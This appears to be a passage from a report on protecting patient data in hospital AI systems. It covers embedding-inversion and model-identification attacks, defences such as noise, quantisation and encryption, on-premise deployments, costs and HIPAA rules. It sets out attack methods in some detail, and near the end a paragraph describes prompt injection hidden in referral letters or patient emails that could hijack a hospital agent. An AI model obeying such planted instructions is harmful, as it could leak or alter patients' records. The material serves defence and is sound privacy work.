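An attacker could usually identify the model that produced the embeddings. An embedding's length narrows the choice, since text-embedding-3-small normally gives 1,536 numbers and Mistral's mistral-embed gives 1,024. A stolen backup may include software settings that name the model. The attacker could also embed a stock phrase from clinical notes with each likely model and look for close matches among the stolen embeddings. Jha and colleagues found that embeddings of the same text from unrelated models had a similarity near zero, so a wrong guess should be obvious.

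Even someone without any embeddings may be able to identify the model. In July 2026, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, did so using only the documents that a search system returned. The attacker sends the system a question, then runs the same question through each candidate model on a copy of the same documents. The comparison uses the Jaccard index, the number of documents that appear in both results divided by the number that appear in either:

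*J* = |*S* ∩ *C*| / |*S* ∪ *C*|

If the system returned leaflets 1, 2 and 3 and a candidate returned 1, 2 and 4, *J* would be 2/4, or 0.5, and the attacker would rule that candidate out. The attacker continues until one candidate is left.

Raelijohn and colleagues tested 13 freely available embedding models. When the system returned three documents, 1,249 of 7,433 ordinary questions and all 11 strings of random letters were each enough to tell the models apart. In a test on ready-made software, the language model usually refused to answer the random strings, but the search still returned documents, which were all the attacker needed. Discarding weak matches made the attack much harder but also worsened the search results of some models.

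The attack assumes that the documents are public and that the embedding model used is among the candidates. Patient records aren't public, but a hospital might use the same embedding model for its records and for a website assistant that searches published leaflets. An outsider could then identify the model through the website and use that knowledge if the records database were later stolen.

### Passage length and subject matter

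The length of the stored passages probably limits these attacks more than secrecy about the model does. Zero2Text and Xiao's attack worked with at most 32 tokens, and Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on passages of 64 tokens. AnythingLLM, the software in Raelijohn and colleagues' test, splits documents into chunks of 1,000 units by default. If the units are characters, a chunk is about 250 tokens, roughly twice the length of the longest passage on which Morris and colleagues tested vec2text. If the units are tokens, a chunk is about eight times the length of that passage.

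Hospitals usually choose the chunk size to improve search. Short chunks let the software find the one sentence that mentions a drug allergy, but their embeddings are easier to invert.

Clinical subject matter protects the hospital's notes only if the attacker has no similar text to train on. Vec2text recovered most names from embeddings of clinical notes after training on Wikipedia, and an attacker could improve on that by training on public de-identified notes such as MIMIC-III. An insider at Larch Street Clinic would have the best training text, because it would include the clinic's own abbreviations and stock phrases. The insider would probably also know which embedding model the clinic used, or have a copy of it if the clinic ran its own.

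## Protecting stored embeddings

A hospital that cannot rule out the theft of its vector database can limit what a thief would learn from it by making the embeddings less precise, encrypting them, or removing identifying details from the notes before embedding them. Any change to the embeddings has to leave the search working, which is difficult because the same distances that help a doctor find a relevant note also help an attacker work out its wording.

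### Random noise

The simplest defence adds a small random amount to every number in an embedding. If *f*(*x*) is the embedding of a text *x*, the hospital stores

*f*(*x*) + λ × noise

The noise is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ sets its strength.

Morris and colleagues tested this defence against vec2text in 2023, using 32-token texts and the GTR-base model. They measured search quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. They measured how closely the reconstructed text matched the original with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on how many short word sequences two texts share. The appendix to their paper gives these averages.

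| λ | Search quality (nDCG@10) | Reconstruction (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

The paper's main text reports that search still works with noise of λ = 0.1 while BLEU drops by 10%, but that description fits the table row for λ = 0.001. A hospital that chose 0.1 would destroy its own search because the noise would outweigh the embeddings. Many models scale each embedding to a length of 1. Noise spread over 768 dimensions has a length of about λ × √768, which is 0.28 at λ = 0.01 but 2.8 at λ = 0.1, nearly three times the length of the embedding. The same λ adds more noise to an embedding with more dimensions, so a hospital has to choose λ for its own model.

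Seputis and colleagues repeated the test on five collections and also found the best trade-off at λ = 0.01. They warn that a badly chosen λ can easily damage search.

Morris and colleagues noted that an attacker might still infer the clinical area or the treatment from a noisy embedding. Noise also offers little protection against an attacker who embeds a guess and searches for the closest entries, because the hospital chose the noise level λ so that searches would still work.

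### Removing the noise

The 2023 attack was trained only on clean embeddings. In August 2026, Wang, Cui and colleagues tested DAEI, an attack designed for noisy embeddings, in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*.

Vec2text corrects each guess by comparing the guess's embedding with the stolen one. If the embedding model also returns noisy embeddings to the attacker, both sides of the comparison contain noise, with a combined length of about 0.39 at λ = 0.01. The real difference shrinks as the guess improves, but the noise does not, so later corrections are based mostly on noise.

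DAEI first passes both embeddings through a network *h* that removes some of the noise. Normally the attacker would train such a network by comparing its output with clean embeddings. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has none, and used a statistical formula, Stein's unbiased risk estimate, that estimates the network's error from a noisy embedding *y* alone:

|*h*(*y*) − *y*|² + 2λ² × div *h*(*y*) − *d*λ²

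Here *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding, and div *h*(*y*) measures how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. For a network that returned its input unchanged, the first term would be zero and div *h*(*y*) would be *d*. The total would be *d*λ², the average squared length of the noise remaining in the output.

Wang and colleagues trained the attack on up to seven million texts from web search and question-and-answer collections, then tested it on 32-token texts with λ = 0.01.

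| Text | Vec2text, no noise | Vec2text, trained and tested with noise | DAEI, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web text, GTR-base | 62.5 | 19.2 | 48.8 |
| General web text, GTE-base | 43.9 | 12.5 | 31.5 |
| Medical exam questions | 66.9 | 17.4 | 48.7 |

On GTR-base, DAEI's BLEU score on noisy embeddings was about a fifth lower than vec2text's score on clean ones. In the 2023 test, noise had cut vec2text's score by nearly nine-tenths. Varying the noise level also gives little protection, since DAEI was trained at λ = 0.01 but still scored 39.7 at λ = 0.02.

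The study did not include clinical notes or measure how many names the attack recovered. But its assumption about clean embeddings makes its attacker weaker than many real ones. If a hospital buys embeddings from OpenAI and adds its own noise, attackers can buy clean embeddings from the same source. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* describes such access as realistic for common models.

A hospital can also accidentally weaken the protection that noise provides if its software embeds unchanged notes again, with fresh noise, whenever it rebuilds the index. A thief with nine old backups could average the nine versions of a note's embedding and cut the noise to a third. The hospital should add noise once and keep the result.

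### Storing fewer digits

Quantisation stores each number less precisely. The 8-bit version replaces each 32-bit number with a whole number between −127 and 127. If the largest number in an embedding is 0.50, the software multiplies every number by 127/0.50 = 254 and rounds, so −0.20 becomes −51 and 0.031 becomes 8. Dividing by 254 gives −0.2008 and 0.0315. The method needs no tuning and cuts storage to a quarter.

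Seputis and colleagues measured its effect on search and on vec2text.

| Collection | Search quality, before and after | Reconstruction (BLEU), before and after |
|---|---|---|
| ArguAna (arguments) | 0.281, 0.281 | 59.1, 19.0 |
| NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) | 0.246, 0.245 | 63.1, 20.7 |
| SciFact (scientific abstracts) | 0.261, 0.256 | 56.6, 24.2 |
| FiQA (finance) | 0.207, 0.206 | 38.5, 16.0 |
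| Quora (short questions) | 0.844, 0.844 | 35.9, 27.3 |

Quantising the embeddings barely affected search, but it made the original text much harder to reconstruct on four of the five collections. The exception was Quora, whose texts average about 16 tokens. Doctors' search questions are about as short, so quantisation may protect them least.

The drop on the other collections is surprisingly large. Rounding moves each number by at most 1/254 of the largest one. If the largest were 0.15, the change would be at most 0.0006, less than the typical change from noise at λ = 0.001. That noise lowered vec2text's score by only a tenth in 2023. The rounded embedding also holds 6,144 bits, far more than the roughly 480 that a 32-token text needs. Vec2text may perform poorly on kinds of error that were absent from its training.

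Seputis and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who rounded the training examples in the same way might recover some of the lost detail, but they did not test this. Given the results for noise, a hospital should use quantisation to save memory and not count on any privacy gain.

### Learned changes

Random noise disturbs useful and sensitive information alike. In *TextCrafter*, Tang, Jiang and Niu (2025) instead trained a network to choose how to alter each embedding. They rewarded it for keeping the altered embedding close to the original, for moving it towards the centre of a group of similar embeddings, and for making a second model less likely to detect personal information in it. The change always has the same length, which the user sets.

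The altered embeddings were tested on four classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Vec2text's reconstructions of the text scored below 3 on BLEU in all four. Classification accuracy was between 74.5% and 79%, compared with 63% to 73% for plain noise at λ = 0.1 and 86% to 98.5% without protection.

On one task, which used sentences about drug side effects, accuracy fell from 98% to 75%. The F1 score, averaged with equal weight for each category, fell further, from 96.9 to 50.9, so the classifier probably got most of the rarer category wrong. A hospital using it to find uncommon drug reactions would then miss many of them.

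Tang and colleagues did not test TextCrafter on retrieval, and their attacker did not adapt to the defence. TextCrafter is promising for sharing data for classification, but the experiment gives a hospital little reason to use it for retrieval.

*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) describes a narrower defense, meant to hide chosen sensitive words while keeping the embedding useful for other purposes. This suits names better than diagnoses, because if the hospital hides "acromegaly", a doctor who searches for the disease may no longer find the note.

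### Encrypting the embeddings

Ordinary encryption makes a stolen disk or backup unreadable without the key. But the database normally has to decrypt the embeddings to compare them, so this encryption does not protect them from the firm that runs the database or from an intruder who controls it while it is running.

Some schemes let the host search embeddings without decrypting them. *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) describes one of the simplest, which multiplies all embeddings by a number that only the user knows. By itself, this does not hide much, because it changes an embedding's length but not its direction. For example, multiplying (3, 4) by 7 gives (21, 28), but both vectors become (0.6, 0.8) when an attacker scales them to a length of 1.

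Distance-preserving encryption also moves each embedding a little, so the host can still tell roughly which ones are close together. In *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (2026), this method cut the BLEU score of text reconstructed from embeddings from 83.0 to 12.4. The encryption added 15 milliseconds to the roughly 80 needed to embed 128 queries. Stronger settings made the ranking less accurate, so the system had to fetch more records to be sure of including the right ones.

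Adding noise lowered BLEU by a similar amount until an attacker adapted to it. If an encryption scheme only scales and moves embeddings of length 1, an attacker can undo the scaling and get something close to a noisy embedding. A denoising attack might then work, although Wang and colleagues did not try it on encrypted embeddings.

Homomorphic encryption gives much stronger protection because the host calculates with encrypted numbers and gets an encrypted answer. For example, to compare (3, 4) with (4, 3), the host multiplies and adds the encrypted values to get an encrypted 24, which only the clinic can decrypt. *PRAG* (2026) applies this method to a whole database. The host sorts encrypted embeddings into clusters and links similar ones within each cluster, so it does not have to compare a question with every record.

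These protections take extra computing time. The review *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that the calculations and extra network traffic can become a bottleneck when a database is large or many people search at once. For that reason, the experiments in *GoldenRetriever* (2026) used small sets of documents instead of full collections.

### What the host learns from encrypted searches

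A host that cannot read any record may still see which records each search returns. *More Than You Expect!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, November 2026) showed that these lists of results can reveal what the records are about.

The SAGE attack works because searches tend to return similar records together. It scores each pair of records with the Jaccard index. If three searches returned both the falconer's note and another note, and six returned at least one of them, the score is 0.5. SAGE then groups records with high scores. The scores don't identify a group's subject, so the attacker needs some outside knowledge to label it as cardiology or skin disease, for example.

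Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 100,000 medical exam questions in 21 subjects, using 2,000 searches that each returned 100 records. An attacker who already knew the subjects of 1% of the records could assign 47.0% of the other returned records to the right subject, compared with 4.7% by random guessing. The attacker also identified the subject of 52.5% of the searches.

The test was repeated on Quiver, an open-source vector database, with distance-preserving encryption switched on. At the strongest encryption setting, searches found on average only 77 of the 100 closest records, but the attack was hardly affected, with an accuracy of 46.9%.

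The attack's accuracy depended on the attacker's outside knowledge. An attacker who knew only how common each subject was got 7.3% right, which is worse than the 9.6% from always guessing the most common subject. An attacker who knew 100 of the records (0.1%) got 35.7% right. An insider at a hospital could look up 100 charts in a day, while the database host would have trouble linking any record to a diagnosis.

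An attacker who learns only a note's medical subject learns much less than one who reads the note. The subject matters most when the attacker knows which entries belong to a particular patient, because learning that several of them concern psychiatry could by itself harm the patient.

Replacing record numbers with fixed codes does not help, since the host can still see when the same code comes back. Changing the codes regularly weakened the attack in an idealised test, but Zhang and colleagues warn that other clues might let the host link old codes to new ones. The SAGE attack does not work against some systems that hide which records a search touches, but these systems need additional computing or network traffic.

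### Redaction, access and deletion

Strong encryption protects stored embeddings even if inversion methods improve, but only while the key stays secret. Redaction before embedding does not depend on a key, because an attacker cannot recover a name from the embedding if the hospital removed it from the note beforehand.

Removing names from records before embedding them makes search only slightly worse if the software keeps the patient number in a separate field and uses it to select the patient's records before comparing embeddings. The hospital then has to protect that field, and it should also remove names from the questions doctors type.

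A clinic may not need an outside database host. An index of 100,000 passages, each stored as 1,536 four-byte numbers, takes up about 0.6 gigabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary computer's memory. Keeping the index in-house removes the host as a possible attacker. But if the clinic uses an outside embedding model, that model's provider still receives the text.

Staff and programs that only need search results should not be able to export embeddings. The hospital also has to control and record access to the index files and their backups, because copying a file leaves no entry in the search log.

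Deleting a record does not always erase its embedding. *Ghost Vectors* tested three widely used tools by deleting 500 of 5,000 records. In ChromaDB, searches no longer returned the deleted records, but all 500 embeddings were still in the index file. The FAISS index tested has no deletion function. Weaviate's files grew after the deletion, which suggests that the embeddings were still there, although the researchers could not extract them.

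Vec2text recovered 49.9% of the surnames from deleted embeddings of invented clinical records. It reconstructed almost nothing from embeddings of 100 real intensive-care notes full of doctors' shorthand. The second result is somewhat reassuring, but a thief can keep stolen embeddings until a better way to reconstruct the text appears.

The researchers propose encrypting the embeddings and destroying the key when the hospital deletes the record. This works only if no copy of the key survives, and an ordinary delete command in a SQLite database can leave the key recoverable on the disk. If one key covers many patients, the software must first re-encrypt the other patients' embeddings under a new key. A small clinic could instead rebuild the index from the remaining notes and delete the old backups.

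### Whether an embedding of PHI is itself PHI

A database entry that includes a patient number or an unredacted passage is PHI regardless of what the embedding reveals, because it links information about care to a person.

The legal status of an embedding on its own is less clear-cut, but the HHS guidance on derived codes supports treating it as PHI when the hospital embedded an unredacted note. Morris and colleagues argue that embeddings deserve the same protection as raw text, "technically and perhaps legally". By the same logic, the embedding of a properly de-identified note should be no more identifying than the note.

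An altered embedding might qualify as de-identified through Expert Determination. The expert would have to test it against attackers who know about the alteration and set an end date for the finding. An expert who had approved noise at λ = 0.01 based on the 2023 results would have had to reconsider in August 2026.

In October 2025 the DSK, the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, issued guidance on retrieval systems, *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode*. It tells organisations to remove or anonymise unneeded personal data when they prepare documents for the database. It also treats a vector database as easier to manage than a trained model, because the organisation can update, delete and disclose the data in it. *Ghost Vectors* shows that the organisation must check that the data has actually been deleted.

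The data protection authority of Baden-Württemberg, a German state, accepts that numbers which encode data may identify a person, according to A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI*. The Hamburg authority took a different view of trained language models in 2024, arguing that training transforms personal data so thoroughly that the model no longer stores it as such (Adatvédelem mindenkinek, 2024). A hospital should not extend that argument to its vector database, because each entry there represents one passage about one patient, while a model's internal embeddings represent fragments of words and patterns learned from a huge number of texts.

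Under the Court of Justice's ruling on coded data, whether embeddings are personal data for an outside host would depend on whether the host could reasonably identify the patients. A host that holds embeddings of unredacted notes can spend a few hundred dollars to train a model on public text that reconstructs text from embeddings, so it would struggle to argue that they are anonymous.

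## Running models on the premises and governing staff use

A hospital that does not want an outside firm to hold its notes or embeddings can run the software itself or choose an arrangement between that and an ordinary API. These options differ mainly in who could read a note while the model processes it.

### Where the model runs

| Arrangement | Where the note is readable | Who could still read it |
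|---|---|---|
| Public API | The provider's servers | The provider's staff and subcontractors, within the contract's terms, and anyone to whom a court orders disclosure |
| Private cloud | Rented machines reserved for the hospital's account | The hospital's administrators, and cloud staff or intruders who control the underlying machines |
| Confidential computing | A sealed region of a rented machine's memory | The program inside it, and anyone to whom that program sends data |
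| The hospital's own machines | The hospital's data centre | The hospital's administrators, vendors with remote access, and intruders in its network |

In a private cloud, the hospital rents computing from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft, on a network that other customers cannot reach. If the hospital uses a model that the cloud company manages, the company's retention terms still apply. The hospital can instead install an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters so that anyone can download and run it. No model developer then receives the prompts, and no outside classifier screens them.

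The cloud company still owns the hardware. Its rules may forbid staff from looking at customers' data, but an employee or intruder who controls the underlying machine could in principle copy the falconer's note from its memory. The hospital therefore still needs a BAA.

### Confidential computing

Confidential computing makes that copying much harder. The processor encrypts a region of memory, called an enclave, with a key that never leaves the chip, so an administrator who controls the rest of the machine sees only scrambled data there. Recent Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most large language models, have a similar mode.

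The hospital cannot inspect the cloud company's data centre, so it needs another way to confirm that its notes are going to a real enclave that runs the right program. A procedure called attestation provides this:

1. The chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
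3. The clinic's software checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates, and compares the hash with that of the version the clinic approved.
4. If both match, the clinic's software encrypts the note so that only that enclave can open it.

If someone at the cloud company swapped the program for a copy that also saved every prompt, the hash would change, and the clinic's software would not send the note.

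Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is safe. If the approved version writes prompts to an unprotected log, the hash will match and the notes will still leak. Someone the hospital trusts has to inspect the code, which is easier with open-source software than with a commercial provider's.

The machine's operator can also see when requests arrive and how large they are. The hospital has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and an attacker with physical access may still succeed. In 2025, researchers extracted secrets from enclaves on current Intel and AMD chips by wiring a device to a server's memory. HHS treats a cloud firm as a business associate even when it stores only encrypted PHI and has no key, so a hospital should still sign a BAA.

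### A German hospital's own server

University Hospital Bonn offers its more than 10,000 employees a language model that runs on a single server in its own data centre. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß et al., 2026) describes the system and a one-week trial. The server has eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and during the trial ran DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, which the hospital stored at reduced precision so that it would fit.

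The chat page and the model sit on an internal network with no route to the internet. A firewall on the server blocks all outgoing connections except those the hospital has specifically allowed, such as the one to its staff login system. Automated tests confirm that attempts to reach public websites from inside the system fail. If a forbidden connection becomes possible, the system shuts itself down.

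All the tests passed, and the monitoring software detected no outside connection during the trial. A week without a detected connection is weak evidence about determined attackers, but the tests directly check that the block works. Other hospitals can repeat the tests because Bonn has published the code.

The hospital also needed several internal approvals before the model could process notes containing patients' names. The data protection officer asked for a written assessment and a 30-day limit on stored chats. The information security officer required a live audit. The compliance department concluded that the hospital counted as a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act, which made it responsible for staff training and human oversight.

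In July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them still in training, used the model in their daily work through ten ready-made prompts. Afterwards they rated the results and reported any critical errors, meaning false or missing statements that could harm a patient if uncorrected. The table shows five of the tasks.

| Task | Radiologists who used it | Median quality, 0 to 10 | Radiologists who reported critical errors |
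|---|---|---|---|
| Translating a text | 2 | 9.5 | 0 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Improving a report's content | 18 | 7.5 | 2 |
| Drafting a report's conclusion | 16 | 6.0 | 3 |

The model did better at reworking text the radiologist had supplied than at drawing conclusions from the findings. The zeros provide limited reassurance because, even if none of ten users reports a critical error, the true share of users who would encounter one could be as high as about a quarter.

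The radiologists also judged the errors themselves, without an independent check, and a tired doctor might overlook a plausible mistake. The Bonn hospital did not run an externally hosted model alongside its own, so the trial cannot show how much quality, if any, the hospital gave up for privacy.

### Local models against hosted ones

In a direct comparison on the Texas cancer notes, the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 caught more identifiers than the hosted Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Claude deleted far less ordinary text.

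Much smaller models can match hosted ones on narrow tasks after extra training, known as fine-tuning. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) reports that a small fine-tuned model matched a leading hosted model at extracting specified items from radiology reports. The small model fitted on a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. Training on synthetic reports worked less well, so a hospital would probably need real reports to reach the same level. A local model also stays the same until the hospital changes it, whereas a provider may update or withdraw a hosted one.

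Fine-tuning also helped at a Swiss hospital that tested three open-weight models on writing German discharge notes. *Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* reports that a fine-tuned Mixtral 8×7B beat two larger models that had no special training. The result covers only three kinds of hospital stay, and the doctors who rated the notes often disagreed.

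Larger open-weight models can handle broader work. Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan has run Kimi K2.6, a model with about a trillion parameters, inside its closed network since 14 September 2026. *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (Enda, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored 480 out of 500 on Japan's February 2026 medical licensing examination. Kimi K2.6 came out in April, so its training data may have included the questions. Staff currently give it exported files because the hospital has not yet connected it to the patient record system.

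Rorris and colleagues describe an earlier test of the LLM-Anonymizer, a tool that uses a local model to find identifiers and then deletes them from the document. With a compressed version of Llama 3 70B, it removed 99.2% of the identifying characters in 250 German clinical letters. Because this figure counts characters rather than whole identifiers or letters, the remaining 0.8% could be anything from a few characters in many letters to every identifier in two of them. The test also covered only details from the top of the letter, such as the patient's name, birth date and address, and not doctors' names, dates of care or the hospital's name.

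Hospitals have less evidence on local models than on hosted ones. Of the 464 studies that Zhong and colleagues reviewed, 341 used ChatGPT and 74 used Llama, the most common open-weight family. A hospital could run its own comparison of a local model and a hosted one, using the design of a Dutch hospital's study. Eight clinicians there compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a doctor and one by a model, without knowing which was which. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* reports that both reviewers of a pair trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and 85.3% of the model's.

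### Hardware and running costs

A hospital can start with much less hardware than Bonn's. *Implementation and User Evaluation of an On-Premise Large Language Model* (Grünig, Kriebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with one Nvidia H100 GPU at University Medicine Magdeburg, also in Germany. The speeds in the table are for a single user. A 300-word letter is roughly 400 tokens.

| Hospital | GPUs | Model | Tokens per second | Time for a 300-word letter |
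|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magdeburg | 1 H100 | Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 25 | 16 seconds |
| Bonn | 8 A100 | DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion | 25 | 16 seconds |
| Hokkaido | 8 H200 | Kimi K2.6, about 1 trillion | 119 to 129 | 3 seconds |

The times leave out any reasoning the model writes before its answer, and that reasoning can take longer to write than the letter. With 16 requests at once, Hokkaido's server produced 908 tokens per second in total, or about 57 for each user.

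Electricity costs far less than hardware. Magdeburg's server drew about 1,475 watts under load. A year of constant use at that rate would take some 12,900 kilowatt-hours, or about $2,600 at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of a server with eight newer B300 GPUs at $1.013 million, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $555 a day, or 28 cents per person if 2,000 staff used the server every day and $11 if only 50 did.

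Some published comparisons are too favourable to local machines. *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026) compares a $150,000 server with an API bill of $900,000 a year for a mid-sized hospital. It assumes 15 requests per second for 12 hours a day, or 54,000 an hour. Bonn's 22 radiologists made 40 requests in their busiest hour. At that rate, all 10,000 Bonn employees would make about 18,000 an hour. At a tenth of the assumed traffic, the API would cost $90,000 a year, and the server would not pay for itself in the first year. The paper also uses API prices for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, although the hospital services it describes use much smaller models.

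API discounts narrow the gap further. In *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programmers, prompt caching cut the bill for Anthropic's API from about $77,000 to $8,785. Caching lets the provider charge less for text it has recently processed, so a hospital whose software resends the same chart with each question could also save a lot.

A small clinic can do some work locally without any of these machines. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) ran a model with 27 billion parameters on ordinary processors, without a GPU. The model was too slow for conversation but could process a batch of notes in the background. The study did not test the quality of its clinical answers. Redaction needs even less computing power. Morpheus took about three seconds per note on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, and the language model in Burkin's toolkit took about 0.4 seconds per nursing note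 on a 16 GB graphics card.

### How a local system can still leak

An administrator who sets up a local model downloads the model files and many open-source components, any of which could contain hidden code. That code might read a note, but Bonn's firewall would stop it from sending the note out. A hospital that installs the same software on a server with ordinary internet access does not have this protection.

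Staff can also expose a model server by accident. Ollama, which runs the language model in Burkin's toolkit, does not require a password on its local interface. It normally accepts requests only from the same computer, but one setting opens it to the network. In 2024 the security firm Wiz reported a flaw in older versions that let anyone who could reach the server run their own code on it. Larch Street Clinic may have one part-time technician to fix such flaws, whereas a large provider has staff assigned to do so within hours.

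Nowak and colleagues point out that chat histories, prompts and server logs become new stores of patient data inside the hospital. An employee could search them for a neighbour's diagnosis.

Logs also help a hospital catch such misuse, so it cannot simply switch them off. Bonn's works council, which represents employees, accepted the system on condition that staff could choose whether to use it and that the hospital would not collect usage statistics to monitor them. A US hospital could not agree to go without access records, because HIPAA requires it to record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic PHI.

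A local vector database is as vulnerable to embedding inversion as a hosted one. Hokkaido avoided the problem by removing embeddings from its software. Its model searches the hospital's documents for matching words, reads the results, and tries other words if there are none.

Enda and colleagues tested this approach with 180 questions about hospital rules, fees and guidelines. The model answered 97.2% correctly when it could search repeatedly, and 81.3% when it received only the ten best passages from a single search. Most of the difference came from questions that required it to filter or count entries. The single search matched words rather than embeddings, so the test does not show that embedding search works worse. The developers wrote the questions, and none concerned patients' notes, where spelling mistakes and abbreviations would make word matching harder.

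Agents are also at risk of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a text make a model do something its user did not ask for. Nowak and colleagues argue that an agent that uses only internal databases is less exposed, but this seems too optimistic because hospital records include text from outside, such as referral letters and patients' emails. Bonn's firewall is the better safeguard, since it would stop a hijacked agent from sending data out. The agent could still alter records if the hospital had given it permission.

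### Staff who turn to public chatbots

None of these protections applies when a doctor types the falconer's history into a consumer chatbot on a phone. Shryock (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot leaking patient data?*, warns that doctors who use such tools to save time may unintentionally break privacy law. The article, which draws on an interview with the head of a security company, is evidence of concern about this practice but doesn't estimate how many doctors do it.

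The obvious remedy is to give staff an approved tool that is good enough to use. Magdeburg launched its own in March 2025 and announced it by email. Two months later, 322 of the 1,484 employees it was meant for (21.7%) had registered. Grünig and colleagues analysed survey answers from 91 of them, of whom 57 used the tool at least once a week and 40 said it saved them at least half an hour a week. But 34 criticised the quality of its answers, often because it had given false information, such as a reference that did not exist.

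People who like a tool are more likely to answer a survey about it, and the departments with the most responses won free data storage. The survey did not cover the use of public chatbots, so its results do not establish whether the local tool replaced them. The other 1,162 employees may not have needed a language model or may already have preferred another one.

Some hospitals send all requests to outside models through a gateway, a server that checks who is asking, allows only approved services, removes identifiers and keeps a log. The gateway can also hold the API keys, so that developers have no keys they could use to send patient notes through a project that the BAA does not cover.

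The gateway lets through any PHI that its redaction software misses, and a log of full prompts becomes another collection of PHI to protect. A hospital can log only the time, user and service, but it will then be harder to find out which patients a mistake affected. Neither a gateway nor blocking chatbot websites on the hospital's network covers what staff type into their own phones.

Bonn requires staff to complete a course on AI before they can log in, and the login system enforces the rule. Nowak and colleagues did not measure whether the course changed what people typed.

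The case for training, gateways and written policies therefore rests mainly on judgement, whereas redaction and network isolation have been tested. A hospital could gather some evidence itself by counting connections from its network to public chatbots before and after it introduced an approved tool. This would show whether staff had switched, except for those who used their phones.

### Access and risk analysis

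HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard also applies inside the hospital, which must decide which groups of staff need which PHI and limit their access accordingly. An assistant that searches charts through its own full-access account may undo those limits, because a billing clerk could ask about a patient's hormone tests and get an answer. The software should instead search with the permissions of the person asking, and apply them before any text reaches the model. Telling the model not to reveal restricted information is a much weaker control, because the model has already received the text.

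The HIPAA Security Rule requires a hospital or clinic to conduct a risk analysis of threats to all the electronic PHI it holds, and then to reduce the risks to a reasonable level. For a tool that drafts letters, Larch Street Clinic would list every place where a note ends up, such as the model server, the chat history, the vector database, the backups and any outside provider. For each one, it would estimate how likely a leak is and how much harm it would do. A chat page that visitors could open from the waiting-room Wi-Fi would rank high on both, and the clinic could fix it the same day.

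HHS enforces the existing rules against smaller organizations as well as large hospitals. In June 2026, it announced a settlement with the employee health plans of the retailer Spencer Gifts after a ransomware investigation (HHS, 2026).

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). According to its fact sheet, *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity*, the update would require an inventory of technology, regular scans for security flaws, and, with few exceptions, encryption and multi-factor login. The inventory would have to include any model server a department had set up by itself, and a scan might catch an old version of Ollama.

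The update to the HIPAA Security Rule was still a proposal in November 2026. HHS had planned to finish it in May but now lists it as a "long-term action" with a projected date of July 2027 (McDermott, *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, 2026). That date is an estimate and does not bind HHS (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026). The existing rule applies until a final one takes effect.

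The proposal has also drawn criticism for requiring encryption that meets "prevailing cryptographic standards" without naming any. The EHR Association, the trade group for makers of electronic health records, makes this complaint in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026). It wants HHS to name the health-sector security guidelines that HHS already publishes, although the main ones were last updated in 2023.

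HHS published a separate final change to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026, effective 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a notice from the US Government Accountability Office. The change is meant to make it easier to share PHI when coordinating patients' care. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* notes that the version HHS proposed in 2021 included an exception to the minimum-necessary standard. Before relying on that exception to send a model more of a patient's chart, a hospital should check whether the final text kept it and whether it covers the task.

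## Using a local model to limit what is sent out

A hospital's own model may handle routine requests well but answer hard clinical questions poorly. Delegation lets it get outside help with those questions without sending out the whole record. The trusted local model reads the record, sends only the necessary questions to a stronger outside model, and combines the reply with the patient's details inside the hospital. In an early study, *Can LLMs get help from other LLMs without revealing private information?*, Hartmann, Tran and Kairouz (2024) found that a local model could improve its results this way while sending out less private information.

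Research on delegation usually assumes an "honest but curious" provider, which answers each request properly but keeps everything it receives and may try to work out who the patient is.

### Rewriting each request

Li, Raghuram and colleagues (2024) built a simple version, *PAPILLON*. The local model rewrites the user's request without the personal details, the outside model answers the rewritten request, and the local model writes the final reply from that answer and the original request. If a doctor wanted a referral letter for the falconer, the local model might send a request for a letter referring a patient with a hormonal disorder to a specialist, then add the name and history.

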